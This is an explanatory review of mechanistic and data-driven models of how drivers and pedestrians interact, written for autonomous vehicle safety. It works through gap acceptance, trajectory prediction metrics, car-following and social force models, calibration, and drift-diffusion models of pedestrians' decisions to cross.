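# Mechanistic and Data-Driven Models of Road User Interaction for Autonomous Vehicle Safety

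## What are models of road user interaction, and why do autonomous vehicles need them?

A model of road user interaction describes, usually in equations or software, how drivers, cyclists and pedestrians behave when they want to use the same piece of road at about the same time. Traffic engineers have used simple versions for decades, for instance to estimate when a driver will pull out of a side road. Developers of autonomous vehicles need these models more urgently because other road users react to their vehicles, and a vehicle cannot plan its next few seconds without some expectation of what those people will do.

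Wrong expectations can disrupt traffic and endanger people. According to *Defining interactions* (Markkula, Madigan and colleagues, 2020), an over-cautious vehicle causes congestion and frustration, and one that behaves in ways people do not expect may cause crashes. Caution can also be dangerous. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (Crosato, Tian and colleagues, 2023) mentions needless stops at intersections that lead to rear-end collisions. A good forecast of other people's behaviour reduces uncertainty, so the vehicle can count more of its possible moves as safe.

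### Conflicts over shared space

Markkula and colleagues define interaction in terms of space-sharing conflicts, situations in which an observer can reasonably infer that two or more road users intend to be in the same place at the same time, a few seconds from now. Earlier safety research concentrated on collision courses, where road users would hit each other if none of them changed speed or direction. Space-sharing conflicts also include the many cases where someone slows down early and no collision course develops. Whether there is a conflict depends on the observer. For example, a driver sees a conflict when a pedestrian approaches the kerb looking at a phone, but the pedestrian doesn't.

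An interaction is a situation in which such a conflict shapes the behaviour of at least two road users. If a pedestrian waits for a car whose driver neither slows nor looks, only the pedestrian has adapted, so Markkula and colleagues do not count this as an interaction. They admit that such cases can be hard to classify, because the driver may have noticed the pedestrian and then looked away on purpose to show that the car would not yield. *Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (2022), a review that adopts their definition, gives another example that does not count: two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights do not influence each other, because the lights determine who goes first.

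Crosato and colleagues prefer a wider definition, in which a driver who adjusts to the indicator of a car in another lane is interacting with it, whether or not the two are in conflict. The narrower definition is easier to apply to recorded traffic, because a researcher can mark the contested space and ask whether both road users would have moved differently without the conflict.

The most studied interaction is gap acceptance, the decision to go in front of an approaching road user or wait until they have passed. One party usually has the right of way and the other decides. Drivers make this decision when they turn across oncoming traffic or enter a roundabout, and pedestrians make it at the kerb. Researchers often summarize the decision with a critical gap, the shortest gap, in seconds, that a person will accept. For drivers on a side road, *Fast Long-Term Multi-Scenario Prediction for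 Maneuver Planning at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) gives rough values of 6 s to cross the main road and 4 s to merge into it.

A car travelling at 50 km/h (13.9 m/s) is 50 m from a pedestrian waiting at the kerb to cross a single lane. Its time to arrival (TTA), the time it would take to reach the crossing point at its present speed, is 50 / 13.9 = 3.6 s. The lane is 3.5 m wide, so the pedestrian needs 2.5 s to cross it at a walking pace of 1.4 m/s. A pedestrian who sets off at once clears the lane with 1.1 s to spare, even if the driver does not slow down. To stop before the crossing point, the driver would have to brake mildly, at v²/2d = 13.9² / (2 × 50), or about 1.9 m/s². A driver who takes one second to react has only 36 m left and must brake at about 2.7 m/s², which is still far from an emergency stop.

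So the gap is passable but tight, and people will differ on whether to take it. Pedestrians accept gaps more often as TTA grows, and some studies find that at the same TTA they accept more often when the car is faster (reviewed in Wang, Ebel and colleagues, 2026, *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*). This is probably because people judge gaps partly by distance. A car at 30 km/h and 30 m away also has a TTA of 3.6 s, but it looks closer, and fewer pedestrians would step out in front of it. The effect of waiting is less settled. Wang and colleagues cite work in which long waits make people impatient and willing to take shorter gaps, but Crosato and colleagues cite substantial evidence that pedestrians who tend to wait are more cautious.

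### Three uses of a model

A model of the pedestrian in this encounter can do three quite different jobs for an autonomous vehicle.

A model of road user interaction can run on board an autonomous vehicle. While the car is still 50 m from a pedestrian, its software has to estimate whether the pedestrian will step out, and adjust the car's speed accordingly. The software usually makes this estimate by trajectory prediction, which means forecasting a road user's positions over the next few seconds from recent movement and the map. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large neural network that fuses camera, lidar and radar data, predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories for the vehicle. The American robotaxi company distils that network into smaller ones that run on the car in real time.

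The model can also control a simulated pedestrian in a virtual test. Waymo (2026) reports that its software has driven billions of miles in virtual worlds. Nobody can script every pedestrian by hand at that scale, and a pedestrian who does not respond to the car makes a poor test of an interaction. A survey of driver models, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), stresses that a simulated driver can follow a human-looking path and still not react to anyone.

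The remaining use is as a reference driver model, which represents a competent human driver against whom a vehicle's conduct in a conflict is judged. In Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h) struck a nine-year-old who had crossed at a rapid pace between stopped cars in a school zone, according to preliminary findings from the NTSB, the US crash investigation agency, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The child reported minor injuries. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) puts the speed at contact below 6 mph, compared with about 14 mph for the company's own model of a fully attentive human driver.

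The figure depends on taking the situation as given. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Probed After Robotaxi Struck Child Near California School* (2026) reported that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, asked more broadly whether the car "exercised appropriate caution" and how the system should behave in and around school zones. A model of how a driver brakes once a child appears cannot be used to answer these questions unless it also covers how a careful driver approaches a school.

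The three uses have different requirements. An on-board predictor has to be fast and give a sensible range of possibilities. A simulated pedestrian should hesitate and make mistakes as real pedestrians do. A reference driver should leave these out because it sets a standard of competence, and an average or clumsy driver would set that standard too low.

### From mechanistic to data-driven

A mechanistic model computes behaviour from stated causes, such as forces, perception, decision rules or payoffs, and has few parameters, each with a meaning. The simplest one for the encounter above has a single parameter, the critical gap, and predicts that the pedestrian will cross if the TTA exceeds it. The pedestrian therefore crosses if the critical gap is 3 s and waits if it is 4 s. Anyone can see why the model made its prediction and can dispute its reasoning.

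A data-driven model, here usually a neural network, is fitted to recorded movement by adjusting many parameters. For the same encounter, it might take as input the last second or so of both parties' positions and a map of the street, and output several possible paths for the pedestrian, each with a probability. No single parameter represents a critical gap, and if the network has learned something like one, it is spread over thousands or millions of parameters.

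Much recent work falls between these two extremes. The pedestrian model of Wang and colleagues has explicit mechanisms for perception and movement. Its estimates of distance are noisy, it can revise its decision only every 0.3 s, and its movements lag its decisions by an average of 0.35 s. Training in a simulator, with rewards for crossing safely and without undue delay, teaches it when to stop, walk, run or step back based on those perceptions. Other researchers start with a neural network and build a car-following formula into it, so that it learns from data but stays near plausible driving.

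### Open loop, closed loop and displacement error

Suppose a researcher has a recording of the encounter and wants to test a model. In an open-loop test, the model is given the first part of the recording, forecasts the rest once, and is scored on how close it came. Its predictions don't affect what anyone does. In a closed-loop test, the model acts step by step in a simulation where others react. For example, the pedestrian leans forward, the car slows down, and the pedestrian sees this and starts to cross.

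The standard open-loop scores are displacement errors. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, a survey of the field, give the usual definitions. Let $y_t$ be the road user's true position at forecast step $t$, $\hat y_t$ the predicted one, and $T$ the last step. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

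$$\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t-y_t\rVert_2 \qquad \mathrm{FDE}=\lVert \hat y_T-y_T\rVert_2$$

where the double bars stand for straight-line distance. Many predictors offer several trajectories, since a person at a kerb really might do either of two things. For $K$ trajectories, the "best of several" versions keep only the one that came closest:

$$\mathrm{minADE}_K=\min_{k}\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat y_t^{(k)}-y_t\rVert_2 \qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_K=\min_{k}\lVert \hat y_T^{(k)}-y_T\rVert_2$$

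Benchmarks commonly set $K$ somewhere between 1 and 10.

If a model forecasts that the pedestrian will cross immediately at 1.4 m/s, but the pedestrian waits, the forecast is wrong by 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 m after one, two and three seconds. Its average displacement error (ADE) is therefore 2.8 m and its final displacement error (FDE) is 4.2 m. A second model forecasts two trajectories, one crossing and one standing still. Its minADE and minFDE, which count only the best trajectory, are both zero. These scores fairly credit the model for covering both outcomes, but a car must choose its speed before it knows which will happen. For this reason, *How vehicles change lanes after encountering crashes* (2026) reports the average error over all of a model's forecasts instead of the error of the best one.

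Closed-loop scores measure what happens over a whole run, such as how often simulated road users collide or how long a gap they leave between them at a crossing point. The test is harder for a model because small early errors feed back into its input and grow. It also requires reactions that were never recorded. If the real driver kept going but the simulated car brakes, the data do not show what the pedestrian would have done next, and a simulator that only replays the recording will keep the pedestrian on the kerb in front of a stationary car.

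### How accurate does a model have to be?

No model will capture every detail of human behaviour, so Markkula and Dogar (2022), in *Models of human behavior for human-robot interaction and automated driving*, ask which details are worth getting right. They consider a model useful if it helps the robot, here a vehicle, to interact successfully with people, meaning safely, efficiently and to their satisfaction.

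Their argument distinguishes two envelopes of behaviour. The feasible envelope contains everything a person could do in the situation, without superhuman reactions, and still achieve the task at some minimum level. The preferred envelope lies inside it and contains the behaviours the person would choose. A robot that pushes someone out of the preferred envelope makes the interaction slower or less pleasant. If it pushes them out of the feasible envelope, the interaction may fail, which in traffic can mean injury.

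The encounter at the kerb shows both boundaries. If the car holds its speed and the pedestrian sets off 1.5 s late, 2.1 s remain to cover 3.5 m. That requires 1.7 m/s, a brisk walk that most people can manage but few would choose. If the delay is 2.6 s, only 1 s remains, and the pedestrian would need to average 3.5 m/s from a standing start, which many people cannot do. A vehicle whose model of pedestrians allowed for such a sprint would have no reason to brake.

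Markkula and Dogar conclude from this that the more sensitive an interaction's success is to some aspect of human behaviour, the more accurately the model must represent that aspect. Here the moment of stepping out matters a great deal, since a delay of 1.1 s uses up the whole margin. Walking speed matters less, since at 1.2 m/s the crossing takes 2.9 s and still succeeds. The pedestrian's arm swing does not matter unless it reveals the intention to cross.

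Markkula and Dogar suggest that when one car follows another along a lane, a simple model that keeps speeds and decelerations within the usual human range may be good enough. But if the modelled car in front never brakes late or hard, a vehicle that relies on the model will not be defensive enough. Merging requires a much more capable model, whose drivers would need to have steady goals, signal their intentions by indicator or lane position, and respond when others do the same. They offer these requirements as a hypothesis, which they propose to test by removing one ability at a time from a model and observing whether the outcomes of interactions change.

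They have reservations about learned models for the same reason, although they expect machine learning to be key to vehicle automation. A network would be adequate if it captured the aspects that decide outcomes. But training rewards a network for resembling the data, without showing which resemblances affect the outcome. They argue that nobody can know whether the network is fit for its purpose until separate research has established this. The same problem applies to mechanistic models, since writing a cause into an equation does not prove that the cause matters. In practice, though, a named mechanism is easy to switch off and test.

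*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (Jiang, Kulic and colleagues, 2026) undercuts the assumption that the most human-like model overall is the most useful one. The researchers built rule-based and data-driven models of people for two tasks, driving on a motorway and handing over an object. They scored each model on its likeness to recorded human behaviour, then used it as the training partner for a robot that learned by trial and error. The likeness scores did not consistently predict which partner produced the better robot. Even when the researchers knew the exact behaviour the robot would meet in the final test, training it against different behaviour could give better results. The study was done entirely in simulation and concerns training, so it does not settle which models are good for testing.

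### A supposed trade-off

Much of the literature assumes that a modeller must choose between understanding and accuracy. *NOVA* (2026), a paper on car-following, argues that deep networks predict that a driver will brake but cannot explain why, while classical models fix the form of their equations before any data are used. *DeepLogit* (2025), on travel choices, reports a trade-off between parameters that a planner can interpret and gains in performance. In physics, *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a similar trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of patterns a model can represent, with deep learning near one end of the scale and fits with a handful of parameters near the other.

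However, a more flexible model is not necessarily more accurate. It can fit more patterns, including accidental ones, and whether it predicts a new pedestrian's behavior better depends on how much data it was trained on and how closely the new case resembles that data. The trade-off therefore needs to be tested, and there is already evidence against it. *Using Models Based on Cognitive Theory to Predict Human Behavior in Traffic* (Schumann, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) adapted a model built to explain gap acceptance to make predictions, and found that it could compete with established data-driven predictors and sometimes beat them.

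## How do physics-based models work?

The simplest mechanistic models treat a road user as a moving body. Some only project its current motion forward. Others add forces or acceleration rules that represent what the person wants, such as to travel at a certain speed or keep some distance from strangers.

### Extending the present motion

A constant-velocity model assumes that everyone keeps their present speed and direction. For a road user at position $x$ with velocity $v$, the forecast $h$ seconds ahead is

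$$\hat x(t+h)=x(t)+v(t)\,h$$

A constant-velocity model predicts that a car 50 m from a pedestrian at the kerb and travelling at 13.9 m/s will be 36 m away after one second, 22 m after two and 8 m after three. The car's time to arrival (TTA) of 3.6 s also assumes constant velocity. If the driver has already begun to brake at 1.9 m/s², the car will still be about 12 m short of the crossing point after 3.6 s. A constant-acceleration model accounts for this by adding the term $\tfrac12 a h^2$, where $a$ is the acceleration and $h$ is the time ahead. The software must keep the car stopped once its speed reaches zero, because the formula would otherwise send it backwards.

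Pedestrians change speed too abruptly for a constant-acceleration model to help much. Someone who goes from standing to 1.4 m/s in half a second accelerates at 2.8 m/s², and a constant-acceleration forecast made during that half second predicts that they will be sprinting at more than 8 m/s three seconds later. Neither this model nor constant velocity is useful while the pedestrian is still standing at the kerb, since with zero velocity and acceleration both predict that the person will stand there indefinitely. Researchers still routinely use constant velocity as the baseline that a neural network has to beat, and testers sometimes use it to move the other vehicles in a simulation, an approach that *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* calls simple but unrealistic.

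Both formulas need a velocity, and cameras usually supply only positions, with errors. Suppose a sensor locates a pedestrian every 0.1 s with a typical error of 10 cm. Dividing the difference between two successive readings by 0.1 s gives a speed with a typical error of 1.4 m/s, so a person standing still can appear to be walking into the road. The Kalman filter, which the engineer Rudolf Kalman published in 1960, reduces this problem by combining each reading with a forecast. It keeps an estimate $\hat q$ of position and velocity and a measure $P$ of how uncertain that estimate is. At each step it first forecasts and then corrects:

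$$\hat q^-=F\hat q,\qquad P^-=FPF^\top+Q$$

$$K=P^-H^\top\left(HP^-H^\top+R\right)^{-1},\qquad \hat q=\hat q^-+K\left(z-H\hat q^-\right),\qquad P=(I-KH)P^-$$

Here $F$ moves the position forward at the estimated velocity, $H$ picks out the position, $z$ is the new reading and $I$ is the identity matrix. $R$ describes the sensor's error, and $Q$ describes how far real people depart from constant velocity between readings. The gain $K$ sets how much weight the filter gives the reading relative to the forecast. If the typical error is 5 cm for the forecast position and 10 cm for the reading, the gain for position is 0.05² / (0.05² + 0.10²) = 0.2. A reading 10 cm closer to the road than forecast then moves the estimate by only 2 cm and raises the estimated speed a little.

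When the pedestrian actually starts walking, successive readings fall on the same side of the forecast, and the estimated speed rises. A larger $Q$ makes the filter respond sooner but lets more sensor noise through. To predict three seconds ahead, the software repeats the forecast step without corrections, so the uncertainty grows. Over those three seconds, a speed error of 0.2 m/s alone produces a position error of 0.6 m.

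### Car following and lane changing

Constant velocity takes no account of the car in front. Car-following models compute a driver's acceleration from it, and a standard example is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*:

$$\dot v=a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta}-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right],\qquad s^*=s_0+vT+\frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

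The inputs are the driver's speed $v$, the bumper-to-bumper gap $s$ and the closing speed $\Delta v$. The first two terms in the brackets describe an empty road, where acceleration falls from $a$ at standstill to zero at the desired speed. The last term makes the driver brake as $s$ shrinks relative to a desired gap $s^*$, which grows with speed and grows further when the driver is closing in on the vehicle ahead.

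*Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) lists typical values for different kinds of driver. The table compares them with those from a worked example, and its last row gives the resulting braking when a driver at 20 m/s is 30 m behind a car travelling at 15 m/s.

| Parameter | Worked case | Normal | Timid | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desired speed $v_0$ | 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 120 km/h | 100 km/h | 140 km/h |
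| Time headway $T$, the gap kept when following, in seconds | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Minimum gap at standstill $s_0$ (m) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Maximum acceleration $a$ (m/s²) | 1 | 1.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Comfortable braking $b$ (m/s²) | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Exponent $\delta$, how late acceleration fades near $v_0$ | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Resulting braking (m/s²) | 4.2 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 2.0 |

In the worked case, the desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1.5 + (20 × 5) / (2√2) = 67.4 m, more than twice the actual gap. The acceleration is 1 − (20/30)⁴ − (67.4/30)² = 1 − 0.20 − 5.04, or about −4.2 m/s². This braking is twice the comfortable rate and ten times the 0.42 m/s² just enough to avoid a collision. It is so hard because the model's steady gap behind a leader at 15 m/s is about 25 m, which leaves the car less than 5 m in which to lose its excess speed.

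The timid driver brakes hardest, close to the limit of what tyres can manage on a dry road. Such a driver would rarely choose to follow this closely, but another car can cut in and shorten the gap. A real driver would probably ease off and let the gap reopen, whereas the simulated one makes an emergency stop.

The model can also represent the encounter at the kerb if the modeller treats the crossing point as a stationary car. Kesting and colleagues work through a case with the same numbers, a car at 50 km/h that is 50 m from a traffic light turning amber. Their normal driver first brakes at 3.6 m/s², though 1.9 m/s² would suffice, and eases to roughly 2 m/s² after about two seconds. The IDM doesn't determine whether the driver stops, so they add a rule that the driver stops only if the model's initial braking is within a safe limit. With a limit of 2 m/s² the car drives on, and with 4 m/s²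 it stops. Whether this driver would give way to a pedestrian thus depends on that limit, which is not part of the car-following model.

A similar limit appears in MOBIL, a lane-change rule whose name stands for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". A driver may not change lanes if the new follower would have to brake harder than about 4 m/s². If the change is safe, the driver makes it when the gain is large enough, a condition that *Automating Traffic Model Enhancement with AI Research Agent* (2024) gives in terms of changes in acceleration:

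$$\Delta a_{\text{driver}}+p\left(\Delta a_{\text{new}}+\Delta a_{\text{old}}\right)>\theta$$

Each $\Delta a$ is the change in acceleration that the lane change would cause for the driver, the new follower or the old follower. A car-following model such as the IDM is used to calculate these accelerations, and $\theta$ is a threshold that prevents pointless lane changes. The politeness factor $p$ weights the effect on others. If a lane change would raise the driver's acceleration by 0.5 m/s² and lower the new follower's by 1 m/s², a driver with $p=0$ changes lanes, but one with $p=1$ does not.

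### Social forces

Pedestrians are not confined to lanes, so their models need two dimensions. Helbing and Molnár (1995), in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics*, describe walking as if forces acted on the person. These forces are not physical pushes. They stand for the person's motivation to speed up, slow down or turn. Leaving aside a cap on speed and an optional attraction to things like friends or shop windows, pedestrian $\alpha$ moves according to

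$$\frac{d\vec v_\alpha}{dt}=\frac{v^0_\alpha\vec e_\alpha-\vec v_\alpha}{\tau}+\sum_\beta \vec f_{\alpha\beta}+\sum_B \vec f_{\alpha B}+\text{fluctuations}$$

The first term accelerates the pedestrian towards the desired speed $v^0_\alpha$ in the direction of the goal, $\vec e_\alpha$, within a relaxation time $\tau$. The sums are repulsion from other pedestrians $\beta$ and from borders $B$ such as walls and kerbs. Repulsion falls off exponentially with distance, and it halves when its source lies outside a 200° field of view. Helbing and Molnár set the average desired speed at 1.34 m/s and $\tau$ at 0.5 s, so the first term accelerates a stationary pedestrian at 2.7 m/s². With their values, the repulsion from a stranger is 0.25 m/s² at 1 m and 1.3 m/s² at half a metre. These rules alone make simulated crowds walking in opposite directions form lanes, as real crowds do.

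The original equation has no term for vehicles. A modeller could add a car as another source of repulsion, but the shape of the repulsive field matters a great deal. In Helbing and Molnár's version, the field around a moving person extends ahead by the distance that person covers in 2 s. A car at 50 km/h, treated as a pedestrian, would have a narrow field reaching 28 m ahead. A simulated pedestrian at the kerb would feel no force from a car 50 m away and would set off with enough time to cross. They would also feel almost no force from a car 25 m away, because the field lies along the car's path and hardly extends to the kerb. They would therefore step out even though the car arrives in 1.8 s and the crossing takes 2.5 s.

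A wider and longer field would hold the pedestrian back, but the equation does not represent a decision to wait. The pedestrian stops wherever the forces pushing and pulling them balance, which could be in the middle of the lane.

### Calibrating the parameters

To calibrate a model, researchers search for the parameter values that best reproduce recorded movement. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, used three recordings from a car with a forward radar in afternoon traffic in Stuttgart, each between four and seven minutes long. They simulated the IDM following the recorded leader and compared the simulated gap with the real one. To find the best parameters, they used a genetic algorithm, which tries many sets, keeps and recombines the better ones, changes them slightly at random and repeats until the error stops falling. They fitted the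 gap because a model that matches it well also matches the speeds, whereas small speed errors can add up to a large error in the gap.

The best fits still missed the recorded gaps by 11 to 29%, depending on the recording and the error measure. Parameters fitted to one recording did worse on the others, with errors of 27 to 41%. Some of the error arises because drivers are inconsistent. At three red lights, the same driver stopped 1.39, 1.42 and 1.64 m behind the car in front, but the IDM has a single value for this distance.

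The fitted values are also less meaningful than their names suggest. Two of the three recordings gave a desired speed of about 250 km/h, the highest the search allowed, because those drivers were stuck behind others throughout and never showed how fast they wanted to go. Comfortable braking ranged from 0.6 to 3.7 m/s². Even a clearly defined parameter can be impossible to estimate from the available data. Lane-change data are scarcer still, and Jiang and colleagues used standard MOBIL values from the literature because their motorway recordings contained too few lane changes to fit the parameters.

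The social force model is harder to calibrate. Kretz, Lohmiller and Sukennik (2018) work for PTV Group, which sells simulators built on the model, so they are likely to know it well. In *Some Indications on how to Calibrate the Social Force Model*, they point out that most of its parameters have no immediate interpretation. Changing one parameter affects many aspects of walking, and each of those aspects also depends on other parameters. A force-based model is therefore not necessarily easier to understand than a data-driven one.

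### What the models leave out

The IDM uses the exact gap and closing speed, which drivers can only estimate, partly from how fast an approaching vehicle's image grows (Crosato and colleagues). This difference matters less than expected in steady following. When Kesting and Treiber added a reaction time to the IDM, the fit did not improve, which they attribute to drivers anticipating what the car ahead will do. That finding comes from ordinary queues, though, and drivers can't anticipate some hazards, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van.

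Traditional traffic models leave out driver error by design. According to Kesting and colleagues, they assume rational drivers who avoid collisions. Crashes do occur in these simulations, for numerical or kinematic reasons, but they cannot be used to explain or predict real crashes. This hardly matters for studying congestion, but it is a serious gap when testing an autonomous vehicle, which must cope with inattention and misjudgement by other road users.

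The models also don't represent hesitation. In the IDM, the same gap and speeds always produce the same acceleration. The social force equation has a random term, partly for cases where two options are equally good, but Helbing and Molnár left it out of their simulations. They meant the model for routine situations in which people react automatically, and suggested decision theory for complex or new ones. Stepping out in front of a car is at least partly a complex or new situation.

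The models also don't represent negotiation. An IDM driver responds to the car in front, which does not respond in turn, so by Markkula and colleagues' definition the two are often not interacting. MOBIL does weigh the disadvantage to other drivers, but its drivers don't signal or wait to see whether someone will make room. Modellers can fix some gaps one at a time, but each fix adds parameters to calibrate. For example, Kesting and colleagues represent frustration by letting the time headway grow by up to 80% in drivers who have been stuck in a jam.

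### Where they are used

These models remain in use because they need little computing power and reproduce traffic as a whole fairly well. Around 2000, Treiber and colleagues could simulate about 100,000 vehicles in real time on an ordinary workstation. The team reproduced the main patterns of congestion on several German motorways by varying only the time headway. In their simulations, jams travelled backwards at about 15 km/h, as real ones do.

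Most traffic simulators still rely on models of this kind. SUMO, an open-source simulator, offers the IDM, but its default is the Krauss model, in which drivers choose a speed that always lets them keep a minimum gap. By default, simulated drivers react once per simulation step of 1 s and plan to brake at no more than 4.5 m/s², according to SUMO's *Car-Following-Models*. The commercial simulator VISSIM uses two models named after the engineer Rainer Wiedemann. One suits city traffic and the other keeps a constant time gap, much like the IDM's $T$, according to PTV Group's *Editing the driving behavior parameter car following model*. CARLA, a simulator built for autonomous driving, has detailed 3D streets and simulated sensors. Rahmani and colleagues observe that all three simulators typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recordings. In their view, such rules capture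 traffic in aggregate but poorly reproduce how much individuals vary.

Pedestrians in VISSIM can follow the social force model as they walk, but separate rules determine who goes first when they meet cars. PTV Group's *Modeling interaction between vehicles and pedestrians* tells users to set up these encounters with signals, priority rules and marked conflict areas. SUMO takes a similar approach. A 2025 reply on its mailing list, *Pedestrian Interaction with Vehicles*, explains that users can choose whether a crossing gives pedestrians priority, and can make some vehicles ignore pedestrians altogether or disregard other road users at junctions with a set probability.

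## How do cognitive models explain a decision to cross or to wait?

Cognitive models explain how a pedestrian at the kerb decides to cross, using theories that psychologists developed for laboratory tasks. Physics-based models can simulate the pedestrian's movement after they set off, but do not explain the decision. For road crossing, researchers have relied mainly on evidence accumulation, also called drift diffusion, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978.

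In a typical laboratory task, a person watches a cloud of moving dots and says whether it drifts left or right. The theory assumes that each moment supplies a little unreliable evidence. The person adds it up and responds when the total reaches a threshold:

$$dx=\xi\,dt+\sigma\,dW$$

$x$ is the running total of evidence, which starts at zero. The drift $\xi$ is the average rate at which evidence builds up, and $\sigma\,dW$ is random noise. For a pedestrian, reaching $+a$ means crossing and reaching $-a$ means waiting. The response time is the time to reach a threshold plus a "non-decision time" for seeing the car and starting to move.

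With constant drift and $\sigma=1$, the share of people who cross and the average time to reach a threshold are

$$P(\text{cross})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\xi a}},\qquad \bar t=\frac{a}{\xi}\tanh(\xi a)$$

Theisen, Schießl and colleagues (2024), in *Pedestrians’ road-crossing decisions*, had 135 people watch videos of an approaching car and press one key to cross or another to wait. For a car 5 s away at 60 km/h, their simplest model has a drift of 0.74, a threshold of 0.87 and a non-decision time of 0.50 s. With these values, it predicts 79% crossing and an average response time of 1.2 s. In the experiment, 76% crossed. For a car 5 s away at 20 km/h, the drift is −0.35 and the threshold hardly changes. The model then predicts 35% crossing, and 34% crossed.

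The researchers fitted the model to these same responses, so the match shows only that the equation can describe them. The model does explain why more cautious decisions take longer. In the first case, raising the threshold from 0.87 to 1.5 would increase the share crossing to 90%, because noise would less often push people to the wrong side, but the average response would take 2.1 s.

### Running the encounter at the kerb

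In traffic the evidence changes while the person is deciding, because the car keeps coming. Pekkanen, Giles and colleagues (2021), in *Variable-Drift Diffusion Models of Pedestrian Road-Crossing Decisions*, therefore let the drift vary with what the pedestrian sees. Their model has a single threshold, for crossing, and a pedestrian who has not reached it is simply still waiting:

$$\frac{dA}{dt}=-\alpha A+s(t)+\varepsilon(t),\qquad s(t)=\arctan\big(m(\bar\tau-\bar\tau')\big)$$

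$$\bar\tau=\tau+\beta_D\left(\frac{D}{v'}-\tau\right)+\beta_{\dot\tau}(\dot\tau+1)+\beta_H H$$

$A$ is the accumulated evidence, $s$ the incoming evidence and $\varepsilon$ the noise. The "generalised" TTA, $\bar\tau$, is the actual TTA, $\tau$, plus corrections for the car's distance $D$, for braking, and for a signal from the driver ($H$ is 1 when there is one). The pedestrian expects a typical car to travel at speed $v'$, which the researchers set at 50 km/h. Once the car has passed, they treat $\bar\tau$ as infinite.

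| Parameter | Meaning | Fitted value |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ | How fast old evidence fades | 1.84 |
| $m$ | How sharply the incoming evidence responds to $\bar\tau$ | 0.59 |
| $\bar\tau'$ | Generalised TTA at which evidence turns against crossing | 1.64 s |
| $A'$ | Threshold for setting off | 0.84 |
| $\sigma$ | Strength of the noise | 0.64 |
| $\beta_D$ | Weight of distance | 0.75 |
| $\beta_{\dot\tau}$ | Weight of braking | 0.59 |

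In the encounter at the kerb, the car is 50 m away and travelling at 50 km/h. This is the expected speed and the car is not braking, so the corrections are zero and $\bar\tau$ is 3.6 s. The incoming evidence is arctan(0.59 × 1.96) = 0.86. It drops to 0.52 after one second and to about zero after two. Without noise, the accumulated evidence would peak at about 0.3 and then decline, and every pedestrian would wait.

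Noise pushes the evidence over the threshold for some simulated pedestrians. In a numerical solution of the equations with these values, roughly four in ten cross in front of the car, half of them within about 0.9 s. For the others, the evidence rises sharply after the car has passed, and they start crossing then.

A car 30 m away at 30 km/h has the same TTA but is closer than a car at the expected speed would be. This lowers $\bar\tau$ to 2.5 s and the incoming evidence to 0.48, so fewer simulated pedestrians step out. In the model, this happens because people partly judge the gap as if every car drove at the usual speed.

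In the worked case, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s must set off within 1.1 s to clear the lane, but more than a third of the simulated early crossers start later. Pekkanen and colleagues report the same kind of error, in which the model has some people cross at short TTAs when almost no participants did. This may be partly because they fitted one set of parameter values to everyone, so the model treats differences between people as noise within each person. Some parameters are also nearly interchangeable, with correlations of up to 0.92, so the individual values in the table are not reliable measurements of caution or sensitivity.

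### Yielding cars and signals

The researchers fitted the model to data from 20 people who wore a virtual reality headset and pressed a button to cross. The model's average crossing times were off by 0.22 s for cars at constant speed and 0.47 s for yielding cars. The researchers then applied the model to 40 other people, who walked across a 3.5 m lane between one car and the next in a room-sized simulator. They refitted only the parameter that determines when a car counts as having passed. For yielding cars without a signal, the error was 0.44 s, about the same as in the headset data.

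When a car yields, people tend to cross either early or when it has almost stopped, and few cross in between. If the car in the encounter brakes at a steady 2.1 m/s² and stops 4 m short of the pedestrian, its distance at first falls faster in proportion than its speed. The TTA therefore drops from 3.6 s to just under 2 s, when the car is 8 m away and moving at 15 km/h. It then rises steeply, passing 4 s once the car has slowed to 1 m/s. A pedestrian who did not cross early therefore gets little encouragement to cross until the car has almost stopped.

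When Pekkanen and colleagues removed the braking term from the model, it predicted later crossings than they had observed, so pedestrians seem to respond to the braking itself as well as to the extra time it gives them. This would be something like recognizing that the driver means to yield, although the researchers caution that participants may have used some other visual cue that varies in the same way.

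For half of the 40 people, the yielding car sometimes flashed its headlights, a common British signal for giving way. In the fitted model, a flash has the same effect as 0.94 s of extra TTA. It matters most when the gap is short, raising the incoming evidence by 0.45 at a generalised TTA of 2 s but by only 0.18 at 3.6 s, because the arctan function flattens out when the evidence is already strong.

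### Left turns and response times

Drivers who turn left across oncoming traffic face a similar choice. *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (Zgonnikov, Abbink and Markkula, 2022) reports a driving simulator experiment in which 16 people faced an oncoming car that appeared 90, 120 or 150 m away with a TTA of 4, 5 or 6 s. Drivers went first in 47% of 1,878 turns, and did so more often when either the TTA or the distance was larger.

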